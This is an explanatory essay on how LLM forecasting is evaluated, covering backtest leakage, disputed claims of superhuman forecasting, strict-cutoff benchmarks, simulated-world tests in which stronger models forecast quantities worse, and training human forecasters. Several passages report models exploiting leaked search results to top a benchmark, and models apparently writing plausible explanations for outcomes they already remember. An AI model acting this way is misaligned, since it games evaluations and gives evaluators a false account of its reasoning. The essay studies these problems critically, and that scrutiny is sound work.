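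Reading the models' explanations doesn't reliably expose this. Some slips were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was 100% sure under the instruction that a new country would join NATO in 2023, and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. But an automated check found no reference to later events in over 98% of the explanations. Models trained for long reasoning referred to later events slightly less often than the others but had larger remaining gaps (0.097 against 0.067 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning). Li and colleagues suspect that training has taught these models to build plausible arguments for answers they already have. A simpler possibility is that the reasoning models, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, remember more.

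The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on geopolitical ones. Models probably memorize heavily reported events more strongly, and those are also the events people most want forecasts about.

### Two claims of human-level accuracy

In September 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published the report *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, their system scored 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the Metaculus crowd.

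The system beat the crowd only after recalibration, which adjusts all the probabilities by a formula. Before that it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Phan and colleagues did not recalibrate the crowd's forecasts. The lead of 0.0018 is also small for 177 questions. Even if the system's forecasts had typically differed from the crowd's by only five percentage points, the standard error of the lead would be about 0.002.

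Critics also worried about leakage. Phan and colleagues restricted search by date and filtered out articles that obviously contained later information. Paleka and colleagues point out that such a filter misses some leaks and can also help the forecaster by removing misleading evidence. If an old article originally pointed to the wrong outcome and its publisher later corrected it, the filter discards the article, even though the original would have misled a real forecaster at the time. Critics also doubted that GPT-4o's knowledge ended when the report assumed. Danny Halawi, who led the work on the 2024 test set, tried to reproduce the result on different questions and could not. Halawi published this only in a social media thread, so the evidence is informal, but together with the recalibration problem it leaves little support for the claim.

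The evidence for the AIA Forecaster is much stronger. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news independently and each give a forecast. A supervising agent then looks up the points on which they disagree, and a final recalibration step moves the probability away from 50%. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a statistical tie (p = 0.15). On a later version with 602 questions, the scores were 0.1099 and 0.1152 (p = 0.09).

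Recalibration matters here too, since the system scored 0.1125 without it. But Alur and colleagues also recalibrated the superforecasters' forecasts, and the system still scored better, even with the setting most favorable to the superforecasters.

The researchers also tried to measure leakage. A judge model flagged search results that seemed to reveal later events, and they checked 502 records by hand. The judge had caught 16 of the 25 leaks in those records. The researchers estimate that about 1.65% of all search results leaked. Dropping every flagged response raised the Brier score by 0.0002, and substituting a 50% forecast on the heavily flagged questions raised it by 0.0007. Both increases were smaller than the 0.0034 lead over the superforecasters.

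These checks are reassuring but incomplete, because they can't correct for leaks the judge missed. The leak rate per search result also understates the share of questions affected. If a question draws 30 results and each has an independent 1.65% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 39%. Leaks probably cluster on the same questions, so the real figure would be lower. But moving only about 3% of the questions from an average score to a perfect one would produce the whole lead.

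Alur and colleagues found a clear case of leakage in their own tests. On 1,610 questions from a prediction market, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, ahead of every other model they tried and of the market price, at 0.1106. They then discovered that 17% of its news queries had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions. The model had led because it was better than the others at exploiting leaks. The complete AIA Forecaster, using OpenAI's o3, scored 0.1258 on the same questions and trailed the market.

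To rule out leakage, Alur and colleagues ran the system on markets that were still open in August 2025, without showing it any prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.1002, against 0.1111 for the market price. They say that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. On the 1,750 markets that stayed open, the forecasts typically differed from the price by about 23 points. If they differed as much on the 64, the standard error of the system's lead would be roughly 0.02, nearly twice the lead. The live test also included no superforecasters. Its result is consistent with human-level accuracy, but the evidence for that claim comes from the backtest.

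### What stored knowledge is worth, and how it ages

A fair backtest hides outcomes from the model, but it doesn't have to remove background knowledge, which human forecasters use too. However, that knowledge goes out of date. On Daily Oracle, models' accuracy fell over four years by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models news articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

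These figures probably mix two effects. The four years start before the models' cutoffs, so part of the decline is an abrupt drop when models no longer know the outcomes. Li and colleagues saw GPT-5.1's Brier score rise by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17. The other effect, a slower loss as models' knowledge goes out of date, is therefore likely to be smaller than the four-year figures suggest. Shortcuts in the questions are a less serious objection here, because they should work about equally well in any year and so can't easily produce a decline.

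Knowledge benchmarks may predict live forecasting skill better for new models than for old ones. A model's MMLU score will be the same two years after release, but its forecasts will have got worse unless it has good search.

Without search, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.361 on the 64 live markets, far worse than always answering 50%. In the ForecastBench backtest, removing search worsened its score by only 0.009. Alur and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the market prices in the ForecastBench prompts, which reflect much of the news. A backtest that supplies prices can therefore hide how out of date a model's knowledge is.

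*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) measures more directly what models can do from memory. Its backtest, FABench, poses 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Eight recent models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 on the Brier Index without tools, and between 51.8 and 58.4 with search. Always answering 50% scores 50. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's rank depends more on how much research it does than on what it already knows. They found that accuracy without tools was only weakly correlated with the gain from search (ρ = 0.24), while the number of pages a model read was strongly correlated with it (ρ = 0.83).

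But the gain is only part of the final score. Correlations calculated from the published results are 0.79 between accuracy without tools and accuracy after search, and 0.57 between the number of pages read and accuracy after search. So the models that forecast best from memory mostly still forecast best after research, although with eight models neither figure is precise. Accuracy without tools reflects judgement and calibration as well as knowledge, so this is not a clean measure of how much factual knowledge helps.

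Stored knowledge can also make a model look better at searching than it is. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model could answer 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a static benchmark of hard web research, without searching, given four attempts at each. The paper introduces a new benchmark of 335 questions that each depend on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and no model got more than 2% of them right without searching. The two tests were about equally hard for people, who solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

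Across 11 models, BrowseComp rankings correlated at ρ = 0.87 with rankings on its Chinese counterpart, which is also static, but at only 0.74 with rankings on LiveBrowseComp. LiveBrowseComp's questions concern recent facts, not future events, so it tests search rather than forecasting. Still, the weaker correlation is what one would expect if static scores partly reflect memory.

The evidence for a real difference is thin, however. With 11 models, the 95% interval for the reported correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93. One model, DeepSeek v3.2, came last on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. The correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.77 with that model, slightly above the reported figure, and 0.92 without it. The models also took Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic exam, with search tools, and their ranks on it correlate at about 0.92 with their ranks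 on LiveBrowseComp. The exam therefore predicted success at finding fresh facts at least as well as BrowseComp did, which doesn't fit well with the conclusion in *LiveBrowseComp* that static rankings no longer reliably predict live search.

### Can strict cutoffs replace live tests?

Newer backtests try to close the leaks one at a time. Bench to the Future, which Wildman and colleagues at the company FutureSearch introduced in 2025, lets models read only web pages saved before its questions resolve, so no page can contain the outcome. However, it ranks the pages with today's Google, and its developers acknowledge that hindsight can therefore affect what a model reads first. Its successor, BTF-2, gathers pages while each question is open, so someone has to plan any new set before the events happen.

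*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lets models search the live web but filters the results. It gives each model only questions that fall after a date recorded for that model, often its release date or close to it. The search tool returns only pages dated before the day of the outcome. A second model, which sees neither the question nor the answer, then removes results that contain later information. In an audit of 10,000 results that passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still leaked later information.

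Ma and colleagues also ran four models on the same 300 questions under three conditions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | No search | Date filter and leak filter | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the leak filter added 13 to 16 points, while the best and worst of the 27 model configurations in the main test were 11 points apart. Two backtests that differ only in this setting could therefore differ more in score than the best and worst models. Not all of the added points come from leaks, because the filter discards nearly 60% of the results, including legitimate schedules and predictions.

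OracleProto is still a poor substitute for a live forecasting test. Like FutureX, whose past questions it reuses, it grades answers, not probabilities, so it can't detect overconfidence. Models can also search until the day before the recorded resolution date, by which time some outcomes are already public. For one question about a race in Monaco, a report of the result was dated on the last permitted day.

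FABench comes closer. Models give probabilities, and in one setting they can search only old versions of Wikipedia articles and an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the forecast date. This archive can't leak later information, and it alone produced about four fifths of the gain from the full search setup. Adding the filtered live web made little difference, so leaks through search can't have contributed much to the scores.

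The archive can't control what models learned in training. Most of the eight models came out after 1 July 2026, and several developers don't publish a training cutoff. Wang and colleagues argue that the models don't know the outcomes, because the best scored only 55.0 without tools. That score rules out wholesale memorisation, but a model that knew 5% of the outcomes and gave a 50% probability on every other question would score about 51.3. A leak that small would be hard to notice but could reorder the top five models, which are within about 1.2 points of one another.

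FABench hasn't fully removed hindsight from its questions either. Wang and colleagues disclose that the agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of them. In the first release, 62% of the answers were yes, compared with 22% in an earlier set of 300 Polymarket questions. The difference could come from the kinds of question rather than from hindsight, since many of the written ones ask whether a company's earnings will beat its guidance. Either way, a model that leans towards yes would do well on the first release and badly on the Polymarket set.

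The comparison with people is also limited because it uses just 54 questions. Six of the eight models came within about three points of the market price on them, three of them slightly above it. All the questions also share one forecast date, so a single surprise can affect many of them. Paleka and colleagues warn that this favours bold guesses. A model backtested on 2025 politics from a date before the 2024 election could answer every question as if one candidate were certain to win, and rank first half the time. They recommend several backtests with different forecast dates.

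Strict backtests are already good enough to compare ways of searching or prompting with the same model, because the model's memory is the same in each condition. They can also separate strong models from weak ones if every question postdates every model's release. They can't yet reliably rank models with similar scores, or support a claim of superforecaster-level accuracy without human forecasts from the time. A direct check would be to run the same models on live questions, backtest them on the same period a few months later, and compare the two rankings.

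## Simulated worlds and epidemics: where stronger models forecast worse

Live tests are slow to score, and backtests can leak the answers. ForecastBench-Sim, the Forecasting Research Institute's simulated-world test, avoids both problems. The researchers run a computer game partway, ask models to forecast the rest, and then let the game continue.

On yes-or-no questions about these games, models with higher general capability tend to forecast better, as they do on live tests. On questions about quantities, a study from May 2026 found that more capable models forecast worse at long range. The measure of general capability is again a composite index, usually the ECI, rather than a knowledge benchmark, though the May study also includes a small knowledge test.

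### A strategy game frozen at turn 60

The first version, which Lee and colleagues described in June 2026, uses Freeciv, an open-source relative of the Civilization games. Several computer-controlled civilizations build cities, research technologies, make alliances and fight. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and produce a report of about 300 lines. It gives each civilization's treasury, territory, population, cities and technologies, with past values for every fifth turn, and includes a log of events. Forecasters see only this report.

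The questions are about the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, in steps of 30. In one game, a civilization called the Komi has about 19 cities at turn 60. One question asks whether it will have more than 25 at turn 240, and a paired question asks how many it will have then. A model answers the first kind with a probability and the second with five percentiles (the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th), so the outcome should exceed its 90th percentile one time in ten. The June set had 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 questions about numbers. They all came from 11 games, so one war could decide the answers to many of them.

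To check whether models were misreading the report, Lee and colleagues also asked about the state of the game at turn 60, which the report gives. Nine models took 562 yes-or-no checks, and the worst Brier score was 0.032, about what a model would get by assigning the right answer a probability of 82% every time. On the 165 checks that asked for a number, most models made no errors or almost none. Their errors about later turns are therefore mostly forecasting errors. The checks don't show that a model understands the game, because a model could read every table correctly and still not know that barbarian raids begin around turn 60 at the default settings.

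The questions are also hard for people. Ten volunteers answered 24 of the number questions, and their combined forecasts did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible ranges.

### Yes-or-no forecasts in the game

The table shows how the models' ranks on the yes-or-no questions correlate with their ranks on the ECI (31 models) and on ForecastBench's dataset questions (30 models). Positive numbers mean that models that did better on one test also tended to do better on the other.

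| Turns ahead | Correlation with the ECI | Correlation with ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| 120 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 210 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| All | 0.48 | 0.43 |

At 30 turns the correlation with the ECI is close to the 0.68 found on ForecastBench's dataset questions, but it then falls and partly recovers. It probably falls because the models lack skill to measure. At 150 turns, the nine models in the main comparison had an average Brier score of 0.287, worse than always answering 50%. The overall correlation across 31 models is 0.48, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.7.

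### Scoring a forecast of a number

The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to quantities. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term in square brackets is 1 when z is at least y, and 0 otherwise. For any threshold z, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be z or less?" The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better, and the score is in the units of the quantity being forecast, such as cases or gold.

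When forecasters give percentiles, researchers can score each one with the pinball loss. For a percentile τ (0.9 for the 90th), an estimate x and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − x) if the outcome is above the estimate

(1 − τ) × (x − y) if the outcome is below it

For the 90th percentile, each unit of underestimate adds 0.9 to the loss and each unit of overestimate adds 0.1. The CRPS is approximately twice the average loss over the percentiles.

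Suppose two forecasters predict a state's weekly measles cases a few months ahead, and the count turns out to be 500.

| Percentile | Steady forecaster | Loss | Bold forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 25th | 200 | 75 | 200 | 75 |
| 50th | 300 | 100 | 400 | 50 |
| 75th | 600 | 25 | 1,000 | 125 |
| 90th | 800 | 30 | 20,000 | 1,950 |
| Approximate CRPS | | 108 | | 896 |

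The same forecasts can also answer a yes-or-no question, whether there will be more than 400 cases. The steady forecaster's percentiles imply a 42% chance and the bold forecaster's imply 50%. There were more than 400, so the bold forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.25 to 0.34, even though its CRPS is eight times worse. Even if the question were about 10,000 cases, the bold forecaster would lose little for its estimate of 20,000. It would give an 18% chance, for a Brier score of 0.03. The CRPS penalty is so much larger because it adds up small penalties over many thousands of thresholds.

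The bold forecast could still be reasonable, because the steady forecaster would have done much worse than the bold one if the outbreak had reached 15,000 cases. If 500 and 15,000 were the only possible outcomes, the bold forecaster would have the better average score whenever the large outbreak had more than about a 13% chance. Which forecaster does better depends on how often growth continues, which matters for the choice of test data below.

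### The reversal in the game

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models the number questions. At 30 turns ahead, the correlation between the CRPS and the ECI was +0.67 (again with the sign set so that positive means stronger models do better). The correlation fell as the horizon lengthened and reached −0.42 at 210 turns, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, the correlation was +0.45.

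The reversal depended on what the models were forecasting. The treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games, and territory, population and the number of cities fell in 35% to 48% of them. Stronger models did worse on all four at 210 turns. They did slightly better on the number of technologies, which can't fall, and the overall score, which has limited room to fall. Only the treasury result (−0.46) was statistically significant by itself. The combined correlation for territory, population and the number of cities was −0.26, which could easily be chance.

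Most of this pattern comes from the upper estimates. At 30 turns, stronger models had much better 90th percentiles (correlation of +0.78 with the ECI), but at 210 turns they had worse ones (−0.57). Their 10th percentiles hardly changed with capability. When a treasury had been growing fast, stronger models raised their upper estimates to follow the trend, so those estimates were far too high when a war or revolution stopped the growth.

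Merrill and colleagues also converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts, as in the measles example. For the four quantities prone to falling, the ECI correlated at +0.50 with scores on the converted forecasts and at −0.51 with the CRPS of the original percentiles, so the scoring rule alone can change the sign of the correlation. ForecastBench and KalshiBench score only probabilities of stated events, so neither would detect this kind of error.

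The pattern doesn't come from a single company's models. It was stronger among OpenAI's ten models (−0.80 on the four quantities), and it also held with only the most capable model from each of 16 release families (−0.68 on all six quantities).

### Growth that stops

A strategy game has many interacting parts, so the researchers tried to isolate the cause with artificial data. They generated 50 epidemics from the standard SIR model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Each series rises roughly exponentially until a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30% to 70%. Models received 60 days of the rise as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Those with higher ECI scores tended to forecast less accurately (correlation −0.62).

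The control series grew in a straight line and then dropped in the same way. There the correlation was +0.61, or +0.70 when the drop was permanent, so a sudden fall doesn't produce the reversal by itself. The reversal seems to need fast growth as well, perhaps because extending an exponential curve too far produces much larger errors than extending a straight line. Cases that double every ten days would multiply two-million-fold in 210 days if nothing stopped them. The simulated populations had at most a million people, but the models had no information about that limit.

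Merrill and colleagues did not test cases where fast growth continues. They expected no effect there and thought the test would add nothing. But it would measure the other half of the trade-off, which is whether stronger models gain when their bold forecasts are right.

The ECI also combines many differences between models, so the researchers ran a more controlled comparison using Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Each size comes as a base model, trained only to predict text, and an "instruct" model, trained further to follow instructions (post-training). Every version continued the same 100 epidemic series ten times. The table gives the median CRPS at 210 days, where lower is better.

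| | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 190 | 230 |
| 405 billion parameters | 680 | 23,000 |

Greater size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and together they increased the error far more than either did alone. Post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold on 63% of the series in the larger model and 41% in the smaller one. On 100 straight-line series, the four versions had nearly the same median error. The base and instruct versions of each size share the same initial training, so they presumably store much the same facts, but their forecasts are very different.

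Unlike the main experiment, this one had all four versions extend a row of numbers and calculated the score from those extensions, because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Some extensions reached extreme values, and the large instruct model's plain average error was around 10⁵⁴. The test shows how post-training changed the way Llama continues number sequences, but post-training might affect requested percentiles differently.

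### Real epidemics, house prices and inflation

The researchers then gave models real data, again without labels. All the correlations in the table are with the ECI.

| Data | Series | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Daily COVID-19 cases, 30 to 210 days ahead | 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices, 36 months after December 2005 | 19 cities | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in hyperinflations, 12 to 48 months ahead | 12 episodes | −0.59 |
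| Weekly measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | 1,339 seasons in individual US states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Recent US flu seasons | 50 | +0.14 |
| Explosive flu epidemics, 1919–1951 | not given | +0.22 |

Merrill and colleagues chose the first three sets because growth had already reversed, which they acknowledge is a weakness. In terms of the earlier example, the data include outbreaks that stopped at 500 cases and leave out those that reached 15,000. A bold forecaster will lose on such data even if boldness is the right policy in general. These results show that the failure can happen on real data, but not how often a user would encounter it.

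The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season before the first vaccine, mild or severe. Stronger models forecast clearly better at two weeks ahead (correlation +0.64). The correlation crossed zero at about eight weeks and was around −0.4 at 16 and 20 weeks. However, the result is based on few models. Removing three closely related Mistral models weakens the 16-week correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which is no longer significant.

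Influenza was a planned test of whether the reversal requires very fast growth or occurs in epidemic data generally. Flu grows more slowly than measles, so it should show a reversal only if fast growth isn't necessary. Neither flu set showed one, which fits the fast-growth explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the historical result comes from only seven models and the recent result's interval, about −0.25 to 0.5, includes a mild reversal.

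### What the models knew

The stronger models may have failed only because they were not told what the numbers represented. A person who sees an exponential curve labelled "COVID-19 cases" knows that it will eventually stop rising. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with the subject named.

Naming the country and start date raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39 for COVID-19. The correlation for house prices rose by 0.86 and also became positive. It rose by 0.36 for measles and 0.24 for the simulated epidemics, and didn't change for hyperinflation. A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" helped only with house prices.

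At first, the hyperinflation results seem to show clearly that models can have knowledge without forecasting skill. The researchers asked four models, from weak to strong, what was happening to the economy in each of the 12 episodes. The models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, identified it in all 12 episodes. Both misses concerned Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, where the models correctly described the boom before the crash. Yet a model told which country and period it was forecasting did no better than one that saw only numbers.

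The weakest model got a perfect score on this test, so the test can't explain why some models forecast better than others. It was also easy, because soaring prices are visible in the numbers themselves. Forecasting well requires knowledge of when and how the inflation ended, which the question didn't test. The 46 correct answers therefore don't rule out gaps in that knowledge.

One example does suggest that a model considered the right outcome but didn't use it in its forecast. Forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It then followed the trend, and its median estimate was about seven million times too high.

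The COVID-19 result is ambiguous for the opposite reason. A model can recall the actual course of the pandemic from just a country and a date, and stronger models probably recall it better. The switch to a positive correlation could therefore come from memory, as in a leaky backtest.

One version of the measles test avoids this. The researchers added a single sentence saying that the series showed a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, the state or the year. At 20 weeks the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08, and at 12 weeks only from −0.49 to −0.39. Every model in the study surely knew already that epidemics peak and decline, so the sentence only indicated which part of their knowledge to use. The wording of an exam question usually reveals its subject, while a forecaster may have to work out what kind of process the numbers come from.

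### How far to trust the reversal

The reversal comes from average errors, which a few very large misses can dominate. On the measles data at 16 weeks, the outcome fell below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time instead of the expected 90%, so their upper estimates were usually too low. Stronger models set these estimates higher and came closer to the right rate (a correlation of +0.54 with the ECI). Merrill and colleagues write that stronger models do worse on the more common, ordinary series because of their high estimates, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. It seems more likely that a minority of very large overestimates outweighed many small improvements. The Mistral models averaged errors of about 400 cases, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3 averaged more than 100,000.

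When the same measles forecasts were scored as yes-or-no questions, stronger models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which ranged from a level that 90% of real outcomes exceeded to one that 10% exceeded. The CRPS adds up the Brier score over all thresholds, so the stronger models' worse CRPS must come mostly from levels that real outcomes seldom reached. Capping each forecast at the state's population could remove the worst of this error, but an automated system without a cap would still be exposed to it, which might matter a great deal to an insurer or a hospital planner.

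Limited reasoning probably doesn't explain why the stronger models forecast worse. The researchers ran the models at minimal reasoning effort on all the number series, but when they let three strong models reason at length about 300 measles series, the correlations at long horizons changed by less than 0.03. In the game, the 11 models that reasoned by default showed a larger reversal than the whole group (−0.56, p = 0.07). The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since the most capable one had an ECI of 155.

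Later results from the same institute showed the opposite pattern. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues tested 24 models with ECIs from 131 to 162, and scored each forecast against 1,000 replays of the game instead of one. On Freeciv's number questions, stronger models did better at every horizon up to 150 turns, with an overall correlation of 0.59. The May study had found a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns. In a simulated epidemic the correlation was 0.75, and in the city-building game Micropolis it was 0.82.

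Newer models may have overcome the problem, but the tests also changed. The new Freeciv number questions leave out the treasury, where the reversal was strongest. In the June paper, about half of treasury outcomes at long range fell below the models' 10th percentile. The new epidemic test describes the disease and its parameters and announces any vaccination campaign in advance, whereas the May series was unlabeled and included an unannounced change. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on the same questions under both designs.

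Even the strong models did much worse than a simple rule on the Freeciv number questions. The rule, which adds the typical change seen in other games to the current value, scored 0.07, while the best model scored 0.40 (lower is better). The models' upper estimates were again too low on most questions. At 150 turns, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time instead of the expected 25%.

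The yes-or-no results in the November Freeciv test also differ from June's. On events of middling probability, the correlation with the ECI was only 0.18. Stronger models were much better at telling likely events from unlikely ones (a correlation of 0.72), but every model's probabilities were too low on average, which hid most of the advantage. By design, the test had equal numbers of events from each probability band, so giving low probabilities hurt scores more than it would on a typical set of events.

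On real questions, stronger models seem to give somewhat better intervals. *QuantSightBench* (2026) let models search for information and asked them for 90% intervals around real-world numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome 79% of the time, Grok 4's 76% and DeepSeek v3.2's 62%. All were overconfident, but the more capable models were less so. This measure can't settle the dispute about wild overshoots, though, because an interval that contains the outcome counts as a success even if its upper end is a million times too high.

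### CivWorldBench

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a second Freeciv benchmark, *CivWorldBench*, in October. They set up 475 games and froze each at four points. Besides making forecasts, models have to work out hidden facts, such as how aggressive each civilization is, and predict what would change if somebody edited the game, for example by destroying a city. The benchmark combines all the results into one score.

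They report that this score correlates at 0.79 to 0.95 with results on ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval and Prophet Arena. It correlates at 0.76 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of static benchmarks, so they conclude that it captures forecasting ability in particular. But the 0.76 correlation doesn't show that the general index predicts live results less well. That requires comparing how well the two predict the live scores of the same models, which Li and colleagues do in an appendix.

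| Live test | Models | CivWorldBench | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, tournament leaderboard | 4 | 0.86 to 0.88 | 0.99 |
| ForecastBench, preliminary leaderboard | 4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| FutureEval | 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prophet Arena | 3 | 0.51 | −0.65 |

The general index did better on three of the four, and the exception covers only three models. Even a perfect match between rankings of four models can't reach the usual 5% significance level. CivWorldBench may well be a useful proxy for live forecasting, but there is no evidence so far that it improves on an ordinary composite of static benchmarks. The November version of ForecastBench-Sim raises a similar doubt about simulated worlds. Its combined score agreed closely with FutureEval (0.90) and Prophet Arena (0.86), but only weakly with ForecastBench (0.37).

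Stronger models also forecast numbers better in CivWorldBench, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.92 between the general index and accuracy on quantities. This is weak evidence against the reversal, because the benchmark scores treasuries and populations on a logarithmic scale, where an estimate a thousand times too high counts as an error of about 7. On an ordinary scale, the error would be 999 times the true value. The researchers also limit how badly a model can score on any group of quantities in a game.

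In a CivWorldBench experiment on adding knowledge, Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol calculation tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other games. Its score for quantities rose from 0.27 to 0.37, where 0 means no better than extending the recent trend. Its score for working out hidden rules rose from 0.16 to 0.52. Its score for event probabilities didn't improve (0.022 before and 0.021 after), perhaps because the questions already supplied a base rate for most events. Because the model got the manual and the tools together, the experiment can't separate the effect of added knowledge from that of added computation.

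## Training people and models to forecast without teaching them more facts

If forecasting is a separate skill from knowledge, training should be able to improve forecasts without teaching more facts. Psychologists tested this on people in the early 2010s, AI developers now do something similar with models, and both report clear gains in accuracy. The evidence about people is stronger because the psychologists also measured what their volunteers knew and had them forecast events that had not yet happened.

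### What predicted accuracy in people

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Five university teams entered, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2% superforecasters.

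Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The volunteers took intelligence tests and, before each season, a true-or-false quiz on world affairs, the human counterpart of a knowledge benchmark. One quiz statement was that Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. The table shows how each measure correlated with accuracy, where a positive correlation means that higher scores went with better forecasts.

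| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Intelligence (four tests combined) | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge (two quizzes combined) | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 means that political knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. The paper's text also gives 0.59, but its table shows that this is the correlation between the two quizzes. Knowledge and intelligence were nearly unrelated among the volunteers, and each predicted accuracy when the other was held constant.

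The true relation is probably stronger than 0.22. The quizzes were short, with reliabilities of only 0.53 and 0.64, and correcting for noise raises the correlation for each quiz from about 0.19 to about 0.27. The volunteers were also alike, since all had at least a bachelor's degree and their average on a short reasoning test was close to that of MIT students. A narrow sample lowers correlations. This may largely explain why the figure is so far below the 0.6 to 0.7 correlation between general capability and accuracy among models on ForecastBench.

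The strongest predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. This effect disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at each person's first forecast. People who updated often therefore seem to have done better because their later forecasts used more recent news, which a quiz taken before the season can't measure.

### A 45-minute course

The training figure in the table comes from a randomised experiment that Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. In the first year, they assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups of about 177. Some took a course in probability, some a course in imagining scenarios, and some neither. Some worked alone, some could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

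The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught no political facts. It taught people to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the event happened in it. It also taught them to average several estimates and warned them about overconfidence.

Among first-year volunteers who worked alone, the course improved the average Brier score from about 0.22 to 0.20 on forecasts made in a question's first week, and from 0.20 to 0.18 in the middle two weeks. (The paper's figures are twice as large because it uses the original Brier scale, which runs from 0 to 2.) The project repeated the experiment for four years, and each year trained forecasters beat untrained ones by 6% to 12%.

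Trained volunteers were better calibrated than untrained ones in both of the first two years. They also had better resolution, a measure of discrimination. Training had almost no correlation with quiz scores (0.04 in the first year and 0.02 in the second), so the trained volunteers forecast better without scoring noticeably higher on knowledge.

By a rough calculation from the correlations, the course improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. Someone would need to score about one and a half standard deviations higher on the quizzes, or slightly less after allowing for quiz noise, to be expected to forecast that much better.

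When Mellers and colleagues split the second-year forecasts by timing, the gain from training was significant only in the middle period. In the first week, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones.

In the third year the project added a module on political science, covering topics such as the main actors and international institutions. It later asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each forecast. When forecasters cited comparison classes, their forecasts were more accurate than average, but citing the political principles was not associated with better accuracy. Forecasters chose what to cite, so this is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, but it supports the same conclusion.

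### Bias, information and noise

Training could have helped by correcting a consistent bias, by getting people to extract more from the news, or by making their judgements less erratic. In *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues built a statistical model to separate these three effects. They explain it with a game in which somebody flips a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. The Brier scores below are calculated from their example.

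| Forecaster | Forecasts | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 0.19 |
| Has information: learns the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.13 |
| Has noise: learns an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Has bias: thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | always 36% | 0.20 |

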